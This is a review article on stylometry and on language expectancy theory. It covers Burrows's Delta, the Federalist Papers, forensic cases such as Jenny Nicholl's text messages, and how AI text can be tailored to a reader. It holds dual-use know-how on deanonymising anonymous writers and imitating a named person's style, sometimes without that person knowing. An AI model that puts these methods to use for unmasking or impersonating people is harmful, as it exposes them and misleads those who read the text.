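# Profiling a Person's Writing Style and Fitting AI-Generated Text to a Reader: Methods, Evidence, Privacy and Manipulation

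## What a style profile is, and three ways to fit a text to its reader

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually by counting features of a text, such as how often "the" or "but" appears, how long the sentences are, and where the commas fall. A style profile is a stored description of one person's writing habits. It can be a list of numbers, a prose summary, or information stored in a computer model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Analysts use profiles to work out who wrote an unsigned text, and writers and machines can use them to produce new text in the same style.

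Researchers in communication studies and social psychology have separately studied whether a message works better when its wording suits the reader. Language models have connected the two lines of research, since one system can now recognise a writer's habits and reword a message for a particular reader. A language model is a neural network that writes by predicting what comes next, which it has learned to do from a huge amount of text. The prompt is the instructions and material a user gives the model. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and in an authorship embedding texts by the same person lie close together.

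### Why people write differently

There are many ways to say nearly the same thing. In the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift*, Wang (2023) borrows the example of "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". Stylometry rests on the claim that a writer's preferences among such options recur often enough, and differ enough from other people's, to identify the writer.

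*A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis* (Nini, 2023) offers an explanation for why people differ even in how often they use words like "the". It starts from evidence that people store ready-made stretches of language in long-term memory and reuse them wherever they can, rather than assembling sentences word by word. One estimate it cites is that about 55% of the choices in a text are of this kind. Each reuse makes a stretch easier to produce next time, a process linguists call entrenchment. Because no two people have read, heard and written the same things, each person ends up with a different store. On this account, a person's rate of "the" is a by-product of the thousands of stored phrases that contain it.

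Wright (2017), in *Using word n-grams to identify authors and idiolects*, studied emails from 176 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. One company lawyer, Gerald Nemec, wrote "please review and let's discuss" 23 times, 17 of them as a whole sentence. None of the other 175 employees used that phrase, though twenty made much the same request with the same first three words, such as "please review and give me your comments" or "please review and let's talk".

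A style profile is best thought of as a dated sample of a person's writing habits in particular settings. Linguists call one person's version of a language an idiolect. Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, thought it unhelpful to compare an idiolect to a fingerprint, because the comparison suggests databanks of language samples that nobody knew how to build. Unlike fingerprints, writing styles also change. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, modelled 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, novels, mailing-list emails and Wikipedia pages, and estimated from the data how many distinct styles each writer needed. One style was enough for 21% of the author models, 61% needed two to four, and the rest needed five or more. The models also became less accurate at recognising people as time passed, with a sharp drop within two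 years.

### What can be measured in one email

Here is an invented message from Priya to Sam.

> Hi Sam,
>
> Thanks for the new draft. The budget looks fine, but the dates are a bit tight - could we move the launch to May? I realise thats very late notice, sorry. If it helps, I can talk it through on Thursday.
>
> Cheers,
> Priya

Without its greeting and sign-off, the message has forty words in four sentences, which average ten words and range from five to eighteen. "The" occurs four times, a rate of 10%. About half the words are function words, the common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but" that carry little topic content. *Modelling the Relative Contributions of Stylistic Features in Forensic Authorship Attribution* (Sat, Blake and Pyshkin, 2025) found that function words averaged 41%, with a wide spread, in emails by 395 Enron authors.

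The punctuation consists of three full stops, three commas, a question mark and a hyphen used as a dash. Priya spells "realise" with an s and leaves the apostrophe out of "thats". The layout is a greeting on its own line, one unbroken paragraph, and a first name under "Cheers". Greetings and farewells can help identify a writer. Wright (2013), in *Stylistic variation within genre conventions in the Enron email corpus*, found some, alone and in combination, that distinguished their author even against a reference set of 126 people.

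None of this is a profile yet, because one email can't show whether a missing apostrophe is a habit or a slip. Wright's later experiment compared samples of twelve people's email with the known writing of all 176. The success rate was 20.5% when each sample held 2% of a person's messages and 92.8% when it held 20%. Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, found consistent individual variation in online texts of only about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), but detecting such variation across many short texts is much easier than identifying who wrote one of them.

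### Separating style from topic, genre and register

Much of what a computer could count in Priya's email has little to do with Priya. "Budget" and "launch" are there because of the topic. The rest can be sorted into register, genre and style, usually as Biber and Conrad define them in *Register, Genre, and Style*. Register is the language that suits a situation. "I", "we" and questions are common when one person writes to another and wants an answer, but would be rare in a news report. Genre is the conventional shape of a complete text, such as an email's usual greeting and sign-off. Style, in their sense, covers preferences that the situation doesn't explain and that go with a particular author or period. So Priya's email has a sign-off because of its genre, but her choice of "Cheers" over "Best wishes" is at least partly her own style.

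Unless these are separated, a program trained to match texts by the same author may simply learn to match subjects, because people return to the same subjects. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested for this with Reddit posts. They measured the chance that a model gives a pair of texts by one author a higher score than a pair by two authors, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Wang reports that a model trained without any control for topic scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere on the site. It scored only 0.58 when both texts in those pairs came from the same conversation, and so shared a topic, which means that most of its apparent skill came from matching topics.

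Topic affects function words less than nouns, but it still affects them. In a 2007 study that Wang reviews, Mikros and Argiri took articles by two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics, and found that topic affected four of ten frequent function words. They then kept only the 22 measures that looked unaffected by topic. With those measures, a program's accuracy at telling the topics apart fell from 79.5% to 49%, which is chance, but its accuracy at identifying the journalist fell only from 96% to 93%. This is about the clearest evidence the field has that something personal remains when the effect of topic is removed, though the study covered only two journalists.

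The effect of genre is harder to remove than that of topic. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues had 21 American students write on six topics, each in six genres. A program trained on five of the topics and tested on the sixth identified the right student 94% of the time. When tested on an unfamiliar genre instead, it was right 82% of the time.

Some linguists think it is a mistake to try to separate style from content. Nini treats style as what happens when a particular person meets a particular situation, and objects to seeing it as a filter laid over a finished meaning. Grieve, whose argument Wang also discusses, accepts that stylometry works but thinks it detects slightly different registers. For example, two columnists at the same newspaper differed mainly because one told stories and the other explained. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) says that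 complete separation may not be possible, because some aspects of writing belong to both style and content. In practice, style can be separated from content only to a degree, so comparisons should use similar texts, such as emails on similar subjects from about the same time.

How much it matters depends on the purpose. Priya's interest in launch dates is noise to someone who wants to imitate her manner in a message about something else, but it is good evidence for someone who wants to know whether she wrote an anonymous post.

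### Identifying a writer, and counting the mistakes

Authorship attribution means deciding who wrote a text. Authorship verification is narrower and means deciding whether two texts have the same author, or whether one named person wrote a disputed text. Researchers also try to infer personal traits, such as a writer's age or gender, from style. This is usually called "profiling", as in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), but the term is unfortunate because a style profile need not include guesses about personal traits. Deanonymisation means linking an unsigned or pseudonymous text or account to a person or to another account, using style, content or both. The 2026 experiments in which language models named anonymous authors are examples of deanonymisation.

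*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) distinguishes two forms of attribution. In the closed form, the true author is always on the list of candidates. If Priya's email had lost its signature and only five people had access to the account, the analyst would only need to find the best match among those five. In the open form, the true author may not be on the list, so the method must be able to return "none of these". Most real cases are open, and a closed-form method applied to one will name the wrong person whenever the true author isn't on the list.

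Accuracy also falls as the list of candidate authors grows. Wang reports that Luyckx and Daelemans, using three-character sequences on a single collection of texts, got about 80% right with two candidates and about 11% with 145. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the number of candidates.

Once a method may decline to answer, two figures are needed to describe it. Precision is the share of identifications made that are right. Recall is the share of all findable people who are correctly identified. Suppose there are 100 anonymous accounts, and an analyst holds signed writing by the owners of 80 of them. The analyst's program puts names to 50 accounts and gets 40 right:

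$$\text{precision} = \frac{40}{50} = 80\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{40}{80} = 50\%.$$

If the analyst required stronger evidence, the program might name only 20 accounts and get 19 right, which would raise precision to 95% and cut recall to about 24%. When Sat and colleagues left doubtful cases unclassified in a set of real email from ten authors, average precision per author rose from 84% to 88%, while the share of all emails assigned correctly fell from 80% to 78.3%. The better setting depends on how much harm a wrong name does. A marketing firm may not care much about ten wrong names in fifty, but a court should, and so should the ten people wrongly named.

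### Three ways to fit a text to its reader

Suppose Priya, or a language model working for her, wants Sam to agree to a later launch date and is revising this sentence: "The budget looks fine, but the dates are a bit tight - could we move the launch to May?" The sentence could fit Sam in three different senses.

The first way is to follow the norms Sam holds for a kind of speaker. If Priya is the firm's outside accountant, Sam probably expects her to sound like one: "The budget is in order, but the schedule leaves little margin, and I would recommend a launch in May." This doesn't require any particular person's text, only a general idea of how accountants write, which a language model has from its training. Language expectancy theory describes how meeting or violating such expectations affects persuasion. The norms can be loose, though. *Openings and Closings in Workplace Emails* reports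 that people's sense of which words suit a formal workplace email depends more on individual preference than on any established practice, so a writer who follows the norm may still not give a particular reader what they want.

Convergence means shifting one's style towards that of the person addressed. If Sam writes in lower case and drops small words, Priya's sentence might become "budget fine, dates tight. may for launch?" She needs Sam's own writing to do this, because an accountant's conventions don't show how Sam writes. One common measure of convergence is the language style matching score, which compares how often two people use function words.

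Convergence and norm-following can look identical. If everyone in Sam's office writes in lower case, a lower-case reply to Sam may be adapting to Sam or just following the office norm. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues compared each writer's reply with another message by the same writer. They took the model's probability that the recipient had written the reply and subtracted its probability that the recipient had written the other message, so a positive difference would mean movement towards the recipient. Across 956 pairings of a post with a reply on public mailing lists, they found no meaningful movement, and the repliers became slightly more recognisable as themselves. This is some evidence against assuming that people converge whenever they answer one another. It may not be strong evidence, because the model's embeddings were trained to capture what stays constant in a writer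 and could easily miss a temporary change in other features.

Author imitation means writing in the style of a particular person, such as Sam's manager, Dana. Dana writes in short verdicts and uses capitals for emphasis: "Budget good. Dates NOT good. Let's do May." Imitating this style requires samples of Dana's writing. Samples of Sam's writing or a general idea of how managers write wouldn't help. Dana may have asked for the draft, as people ask assistants to write in their name, or may not know about it.

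How close an imitation has to be is uncertain, because measured similarity can differ from a person's own sense of it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until the drafts sounded like themselves. Measured with an authorship embedding, the edited drafts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' own, but the participants judged them just as representative of their style as what they had written unaided. The participants were judging their own style, and Sam might be a stricter or laxer judge of Dana's.

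The same message can combine these kinds of fitting. A good imitation of Dana, for example, will also meet Sam's expectations of a manager. But each kind requires different data, which affects who has something at stake. Following a norm requires no personal data, while converging on Sam requires a record of how Sam writes, and imitating Dana requires a record of how Dana writes. Anyone who has enough of Dana's email to imitate her could also use it to recognise an unsigned complaint as hers.

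## Identifying authors by counting common words, 1887 to 2013

The earliest stylometrists counted by hand. Mendenhall (1887), in *The Characteristic Curves of Composition*, took up the mathematician Augustus De Morgan's suggestion that the average length of an author's words might identify the author. Mendenhall, an American physicist, thought that an average discarded too much information. Two consecutive thousand-word stretches of Thackeray's *Vanity Fair* had nearly identical average word lengths, 4.507 and 4.508 letters, but one contained 169 two-letter words and the other 146. He counted the words of each length in every thousand and drew the counts as a curve. Each chemical element gives off light with its own fixed spectrum, and he hoped that an author's curve would be as constant.

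Mendenhall's results were mixed. In samples of 10,000 words each, Dickens and Thackeray had nearly the same word-length curve, with 85 eleven-letter words and 29 thirteen-letter words apiece. The philosopher John Stuart Mill used longer words on average than either novelist, but his most common word length was two letters, while theirs was three. Mendenhall attributed this to Mill's liberal use of prepositions. Subject matter also affected the counts. A friend who counted *A Christmas Carol* for him found an excess of seven-letter words in passages that often named Scrooge.

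Mendenhall concluded that establishing an author's curve would take 100,000 words. Part of the method's appeal was that writers wouldn't try to hide habits they didn't know they had. He thought a clear difference between two curves would be nearly conclusive evidence of different authors, but a match would be weaker evidence of a single author, since two people might happen to write alike. He was right about matches but probably too confident about differences, because one person's counts can shift a good deal between genres.

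### The disputed Federalist Papers

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Historians agreed on who wrote most of the essays but disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, used the dispute to test statistical methods on a large scale.

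Hamilton and Madison are hard to tell apart. In 1941 Mosteller and a colleague counted the sentence lengths in the two men's undisputed papers and found averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Their vocabulary differs more, but it is risky to use because it also depends on the topic. Either man would use "war" more in an essay about the army than in one about voting. Mosteller and Wallace wanted words whose rates hardly change with the topic, so they used function words. The best single word they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

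To use such rates as evidence, they needed the probability that each man would produce a given count. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution. If a writer's usual rate predicts $\lambda$ uses of a word in a text of a certain length, the probability of seeing exactly $x$ uses is

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{x}}{x!}.$$

Take a 2,000-word paper with no "upon" in it. Hamilton's rate predicts six uses and Madison's predicts a third of one. The probability of finding none is then about 0.25% if Hamilton wrote the paper and 72% if Madison did, so the absence is roughly 290 times more probable under Madison. That figure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

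$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

If the words occur independently of one another, their likelihood ratios can simply be multiplied together. Mosteller and Wallace illustrate this with simplified rates for three words in a 2,000-word paper:

| Word | Uses in the paper | Uses predicted for Hamilton | Uses predicted for Madison | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
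| also | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.7 to 1 for Madison |
| an | 7 | 12 | 9 | 2.7 to 1 for Madison |
| because | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 to 1 for Hamilton |

Together the three words favour Madison by about 24 to 1. Someone who began with no opinion would end with those odds, while a historian who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour him, but only by about 42 to 1. "Because" adds almost nothing, since both men used it at nearly the same rate, and an analyst would drop it in practice.

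The Poisson model often gives odds that are too extreme, because it assumes that an author's underlying rate of using a word never changes from essay to essay. Mosteller and Wallace therefore repeated the analysis with the negative binomial distribution, which lets the rate vary and so makes unusual counts less surprising. For example, Madison used "according" unusually often in No. 39, one of his undisputed papers. That one word gave odds of about 13,600 to 1 for Madison under the Poisson model, but about 12 to 1 under the negative binomial. The choice between the two models mattered far more than the starting assumptions about how much two authors' word rates tend to differ.

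Mosteller and Wallace began with 165 words and kept 30. Picking the best-looking words from a long list exaggerates how well they work, and a simpler analysis alongside the main one shows by how much. In it, they chose and weighted words using half of the papers of known authorship, then tested them on the other half. On the first half, the two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). On the second half, the gap was 4.5. For one group of words with more definite meanings, the gap fell from 2.7 to 0.9, while for "upon" it did not shrink. In the main study, eight very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together gave stronger evidence than "upon" did, which surprised the researchers. They warned that even some function words, especially pronouns and auxiliary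 verbs such as "would", depend too much on a text's subject.

With the negative binomial model, the method assigned all 98 papers of known authorship to the correct author, though the same papers had supplied the word rates, which made the test easier. It also assigned all twelve disputed papers to Madison. After Mosteller and Wallace corrected for several sources of exaggeration, the odds for Madison were lowest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, and No. 56, at 800 to 1. The calculated odds for the other ten were far higher, but Mosteller and Wallace thought that even thousands to one might be "a bit extreme", given possible events outside the model, such as a blunder in the calculations or heavy revision by Madison of essays that Hamilton had drafted.

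The result still has critics. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* is subtitled "A Monument Built on Sand?" One reason for caution is that editors change words. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" that was missing from the book edition Mosteller and Wallace used. Restoring it cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. The odds still favored Madison after that, but a short email might not contain enough other evidence to offset one altered word.

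### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace had to choose carefully which words to count, and their calculation was designed for two candidates. In the early 2000s the Australian literary scholar John Burrows introduced a much simpler measure that could rank dozens. It starts with the most common words in a whole collection of texts, usually 150 of them in his own work, without selecting those that distinguish particular authors.

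The difficulty with simply comparing rates is that "the" is so common that small relative changes in it would swamp everything else. Burrows therefore converted each rate to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for the collection. As Hoover, in *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'*, explains, this gives every word equal weight. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts, and the candidate with the lowest Delta is the best match. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the rates of word $i$ in the two texts, $\mu_i$ is its average rate in the collection, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of words, then

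$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}-\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|x_i-y_i|}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose the average rates of "the", "of" and "upon" in a collection are 60, 35 and 1.5 per thousand words, with standard deviations of 6, 5 and 1. A disputed text has rates of 66, 35 and 0.5. Author A's rates are 63, 40 and 3, and author B's are 63, 32.5 and 0.5.

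| Word | z-score, disputed text | z-score, author A | z-score, author B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| of | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| upon | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Delta (average)** | | | | **1.33** | **0.33** |

The disputed text is much closer to B than to A. Most of that gap comes from "upon", even though A and the disputed text differ by only 2.5 uses per thousand words for "upon", compared with 3 for "the".

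In *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, Stein and Argamon point out that the averages cancel out of the formula, so the collection matters only through the standard deviations. They also show that ranking candidates by Delta amounts to ranking them by probability under a model in which words occur independently and authors' rates are spread in similar ways. Words don't occur independently, though the approximation may be good enough. It also follows that Delta should only be used to compare texts of the same type.

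Burrows tested Delta on 32 long poems from the English Restoration, half by poets in his collection and half by outsiders. Delta identified the right poet for 15 of the first 16, and 15 of the outsiders' poems scored badly enough against every poet to be ruled out. In Hoover's early tests on American novels from around 1900, the best version chose the right author from 22 candidates for 19 of 20 novels. The miss was a novel that Ellen Glasgow wrote about ten years after the one representing her in the collection. But Delta was worse at ruling authors out on these novels. Some novels by authors in the collection scored worse than novels by outsiders, so no single cut-off could cleanly separate a true match from the nearest wrong one.

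In *Textual Analysis*, Burrows calls common words the "underlying fabric of a text", because an author's preference for storytelling, argument or description makes many of them more or less frequent at once. They therefore also vary with genre. In a related experiment, he grouped forty long poems by how similar their common words were. Twenty of the poems belonged with others by the same poet. Grouping by 150 words misplaced four or five of the twenty, and using only the 69 connecting and intensifying words, such as "but", "from" and "never", worked about as well. Using only the 54 articles, pronouns and related verb forms misplaced fourteen, and the poems seemed to be grouped by whether they told a story, were reflective or staged a dialogue. Mosteller and Wallace had warned of a similar problem with pronouns forty years earlier.

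### An Oz book and a crime novel

L. Frank Baum, who wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, died in 1919. The fifteenth Oz book, *The Royal Book of Oz*, came out two years later under his name, with Ruth Plumly Thompson credited as its editor. Thompson then continued the series under her own name. In 2003 the statistician José Binongo compared how often the two used fifty common function words and found that the disputed book clearly matched Thompson's usage better than Baum's.

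Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, reached the same answer with a different method. They trained a separate small language model from scratch on each of eight authors, including Baum and Thompson, using the same amount of text for each. Then they measured each model's error in predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in books it hadn't seen. A model trained only on Baum should have the least error on Baum's writing. The lowest error identified the right author every time, in ten runs with different samples of text. The model trained on Thompson's Oz books predicted the fifteenth book better than the one trained on Baum's. Each also did better on a non-Oz book by its own author, which makes it less likely that the models were just relying on characters and places.

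This method needs no word list, but it does need a new model for each author, whereas authorship embeddings come from one network trained on many people. Stropkay and colleagues also retrained the models with everything except function words masked out. These models reliably distinguished five of the eight authors, compared with six when the function words were masked instead. Function words carry a personal signal, but the full text carries a stronger one, some of which may be subject matter.

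The best-known modern case depended on much more than counting. In April 2013 a London publisher released *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by an unknown writer, Robert Galbraith. That July an anonymous Twitter user told a *Sunday Times* journalist that the real author was J. K. Rowling. The newspaper found that Galbraith and Rowling shared an agent, a publisher and an editor, and then asked two academics to compare the prose. One of them, the American computer scientist Patrick Juola, tested the novel against Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and one book each by the crime writers Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He used four measures: word lengths, the hundred most common words, pairs of adjacent words, and sequences of four characters. Rowling was the only candidate who came first or second on every measure. When the newspaper asked her, she confirmed that she had written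 the novel. Her law firm later admitted that one of its partners had revealed her identity to a friend of his wife's.

Without the tip, the candidates would have included every novelist writing in English, and Juola would have had no particular reason to test Rowling. His result was suggestive but modest. A writer ranked at random among four candidates would land in the top two half of the time, and would do so on all four measures one time in sixteen if the measures were unrelated. Measures taken from the same prose are related, so chance would produce this result more often. The stylometry gave the newspaper more reason to believe its source, and Rowling's confession confirmed that she was the author.

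### Why a best match is not proof

Courts face a similar problem, with much higher stakes. Methods such as Delta always rank one candidate first, even if the true author is not among the candidates. If a suspect's writing habits are common, many untested people would match just as well.

The likelihood ratio deals with this by asking about similarity and rarity together:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{probability of these features if the suspect wrote the text}}{\text{probability of these features if someone else did}}.$$

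Suppose a threatening message contains a combination of spellings that appears in half of the suspect's messages and in one in 2,000 messages by other people. The likelihood ratio is 1,000. If only one other person, with average spelling habits, could have sent the message, and no other evidence points to either of them, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect sent it. If 10,000 other people could equally well have sent it, the initial odds are 1 to 10,000, and the same linguistic evidence raises them to 1 to 10, which is about a 9% chance that the suspect is the author.

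Coulthard (2013), in *On Admissible Linguistic Evidence*, argues that a linguist shouldn't tell a court how likely it is that the accused wrote a text, because that depends on all the other evidence, which is for the judge or jury to weigh. He prefers to say whether the text is compatible with a person's known writing and, if so, to rate how distinctive the shared choices are on a five-point scale. He adds that counting common words doesn't work for very short texts, so analysts of a single email tend to rely on spellings, phrases and typing errors instead.

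The denominator of the ratio is hard to estimate reliably because an analyst needs to know how common a spelling is among the people who might have sent the message, in the same kind of message, and such data rarely exist. In *TXT 4N6*, Grant notes that the English Court of Appeal criticised a similar calculation about footprints in 2010, partly because the population data were missing, and thinks that linguistic evidence could fail for the same reason. Analysts also have difficulty showing that features are independent. Someone who leaves the apostrophe out of "don't" probably leaves it out of "can't" too, so multiplying the two ratios would count much the same habit twice.

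### The text messages in the Jenny Nicholl case

Jenny Nicholl disappeared in the north of England on 30 June 2005, and searchers never found her body. Messages sent from her phone afterwards described her as living in Scotland with a boyfriend. Police suspected that her lover, David Hodgson, had written them. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, cite the case as a human forerunner of AI impersonation.

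Malcolm Coulthard compared the disputed messages with known messages from both people and, according to Grant's *Text messaging forensics*, identified nine small features that separated the two writers. Nicholl wrote "im", "my" and "myself", and put no space after the figure 2, as in "go2shop". Hodgson wrote "me" and "meself", and left a space after the 2. The disputed messages generally followed Hodgson's habits, although one of them has "my boyfriend" as well as "meself".

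At the trial Coulthard said that the disputed messages were inconsistent with Nicholl's style and compatible with Hodgson's. When lawyers pressed him, he stressed that the language alone couldn't identify Hodgson as the writer, because other people could have written the messages too. There may have been many such people, since writing "me" for "my" follows a pronunciation common across northern England. Grant's newspaper article *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers* goes further than Coulthard did in court by describing the analysis as showing that Hodgson "probably" wrote the messages.

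The finding about Nicholl was better supported, as Mendenhall's remark about matching and differing curves would suggest, and it may also have mattered more. If she hadn't written the messages, they were no evidence that she was alive, and someone else had her phone. The prosecution needed other evidence that this was Hodgson. The jury convicted him of murder in February 2008, and an appeal that challenged the linguistic evidence failed.

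Grant later tried to quantify the comparison, using the messages that had become public: eleven by Nicholl, seven by Hodgson and four in dispute. For each pair of messages, he divided the number of Coulthard's features that both contained by the number that at least one contained. This measure, called Jaccard's coefficient, runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical features. Pairs of Nicholl's messages averaged 0.23 and pairs of Hodgson's 0.11, while every pair with one message from each scored zero. The disputed messages were significantly less similar to Nicholl's than hers were to one another, but Grant found no such difference when he compared them with Hodgson's.

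Grant acknowledges that these figures add little to what Coulthard had already said. The zeros arise partly because Coulthard had selected features that distinguished the two writers. An analyst who knows whom the police suspect may also unintentionally pick out the features that fit. The statistics look firmer than they are, because Grant counts 110 pairs among Nicholl's eleven messages when there are only 55 different ones. Two of Hodgson's seven messages came from a police interview, where he had good reason to disguise his style. Above all, the test compares only two people. Estimating how many others in the area texted as Hodgson did would have required a large sample of their messages.

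## Language expectancy theory, 1975 to 2014: when wording helps or harms a message

Language expectancy theory is one theory of how wording affects persuasion. It holds that a message's effect depends on how its wording compares with what the audience expects from that kind of speaker, such as a doctor, a politician or a stranger. These expectations concern how the speaker ought to put things, whereas forensic linguists study how people usually write.

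Michael Burgoon, an American communication researcher, developed the theory with colleagues. *Toward a Message-Centered Theory of Persuasion* (Burgoon, Jones and Stewart, 1975) reported three experiments. Burgoon and Gerald Miller set out the theory more fully in a 1985 chapter, and Burgoon, Denning and Roberts restated it in a handbook in 2002. Much of the research is about language intensity, which John Bowers defined in 1963 as how far a speaker's wording departs from a neutral attitude. For example, "horrible" is more intense than "unusual".

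### Expectations, bandwidth and violations

The theory assumes that people learn norms for language the way they learn other social norms, so members of a culture share many of them. The language someone expects depends on the speaker (including their job, status, gender and reputation), the relationship between the two people (such as whether they are equals and like each other), and the context (especially how private or formal it is). Sam would expect an accountant to write more formally in an audit report than in a text message about lunch.

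These expectations allow a range of acceptable wording, which Burgoon called a bandwidth. Wording outside the range is an expectancy violation. The violation is positive if the audience likes the wording better than what it expected, and negative if it likes the wording less. A positive violation should move the audience towards the speaker's position, while a negative one should leave the audience where it was or push it further from that position (a boomerang effect).

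If Priya is again the firm's outside accountant, "I would recommend a launch in May" is within the range Sam expects. "An April launch would be insane" is probably a negative violation. But Priya could write, "You would run out of cash for nine days if you launched in April, but not if you launched in May." If Sam expects accountants to hedge such facts, this could be a positive violation, in which case the theory predicts that it would persuade him more than the typical accountant's wording.

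A speaker with a bad reputation can also produce a positive violation by behaving normally. If a campaigner known for ranting sends a calm letter, readers may give it more credit than they would give the same letter from someone else.

In the theory, credible speakers have a wider bandwidth. One plausible reason is that audiences attribute a trusted speaker's strong words to the seriousness of the subject, while strong words from a stranger may just seem rude. Burgoon drew on earlier work for this. Becky Stewart's *The Influence of Language Intensity and Gender on Attitude Change and Credibility* (1987) describes three 1966 studies by Miller and Hewgill that supported the idea that highly credible speakers can succeed with strongly frightening appeals. Later experiments found something similar for "opinionated" statements, which judge the people who agree or disagree as well as the issue.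 But nearly all of this research used male speakers.

Doctors are an obvious example of credible speakers. In *Patients' Severity of Illness, Noncompliance, and Locus of Control*, Burgoon, Parrott and colleagues asked patients how their doctors tried to get them to follow advice. Patients were more satisfied when doctors used unaggressive messages, but they weren't less satisfied when doctors used aggressive ones. That fits the idea that credible speakers have a wide bandwidth, though the satisfied patients weren't necessarily persuaded.

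The theory has seventeen propositions, which fall into five groups:

| Propositions | Subject | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Expectations in general | People form expectations about language, and these affect whether they accept a message. Positive violations help persuasion, and negative ones prevent or reverse it. |
| 4–6 | Who can say what | Credible speakers can choose between mild and aggressive language. Speakers with low credibility, or who are unsure of their credibility, do better with mild language. |
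| 7–9 | Anxious audiences | People who are anxious about something unrelated to the message respond better to mild language. |
| 10–12 | The speaker's own stress | Speakers under mental stress use less intense language, and breaking their own norms causes them stress. |
| 13–17 | Resistance and series of messages | Warning people about an argument creates expectations about it, and they resist it better if it then meets those expectations. Mild attacks overcome this resistance better than intense ones. The first message in a series affects how people receive the next. |

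Only the first group states the general theory. The others apply it to particular speakers and situations, so an experiment could refute one of them without refuting the general theory. This is one reason the theory is hard to test as a whole, a difficulty that AURA Lab's teaching summary *Language Expectancy Theory* also mentions.

### What the 1975 experiments found

Burgoon, Jones and Stewart borrowed part of their original explanation from reactance theory, the psychologist Jack Brehm's idea that people resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom. They proposed that audiences would see certain uses of intense or mild language as "a threat to attitudinal freedom". They also assumed that audiences expect intense language from men and credible speakers, and mild language from women and speakers with low credibility.

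Under the 1975 assumptions, an expert who writes mildly breaks a norm and should be less persuasive, whereas under the later idea of bandwidth, the expert can write mildly or intensely without breaking a norm.

Hamilton's (1987) dissertation, *The Mediated Impact of Language Intensity on Attitude Change*, is the most detailed reassessment of these experiments. He thanked Michael Burgoon for influencing his research and hoped that the dissertation would be "a positive violation of Michael's expectations", so he was not a hostile critic.

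The first experiment, with 144 people, tested language intensity and the speaker's gender. As the researchers had predicted, men were more persuasive with intense language and women with mild language. In the second, with 56 people, the researchers made half of the participants afraid before they read the message. Among the other half, intensity had almost no correlation with attitude change (−0.01).

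The third experiment gave 99 people an intense or a mild message from a man with high or low credibility. The average attitude scores, where a higher score means more agreement with the message, were:

| Speaker | Mild message | Intense message |
|---|---|---|
| Low credibility | 3.30 | 3.31 |
| High credibility | 3.77 | 3.24 |

On the direct measure of attitude, the credible speaker did worse with intense language, the opposite of the prediction, although none of the differences was statistically significant (large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it). The predicted pattern did appear in another measure, the range of positions each person found acceptable. Hamilton thought it was a mistake to rely on this less common measure when the direct one gave a different result. Using two measures also gives a prediction two chances to succeed. AURA Lab nevertheless presents it as established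 that credible speakers persuade better with intense language.

There was also no boomerang effect. In every condition of the first and third experiments, people's attitudes moved towards the message on average, even when the speaker had supposedly threatened their freedom.

In five earlier studies, including the second experiment above, Hamilton then found correlations between intense wording and attitude change that ranged from −0.01 to 0.08. Three of the five had kept the speaker's credibility constant, so their results could not have been near zero because intense words helped credible speakers and harmed others.

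### Whether the gender findings have held up

The theory's best-known claim is that audiences penalise women for forceful language. Burgoon, Dillard and Doran (1983), in *Friendly or Unfriendly Persuasion*, tested a version of this claim about persuasive strategies instead of individual words. They found that people expected men to use more aggressive strategies and women to use friendlier ones, and that both were less persuasive when they departed from these expectations. The researchers also checked the expectations directly and found that people held them regardless of their own sex or how psychologically masculine or feminine they were.

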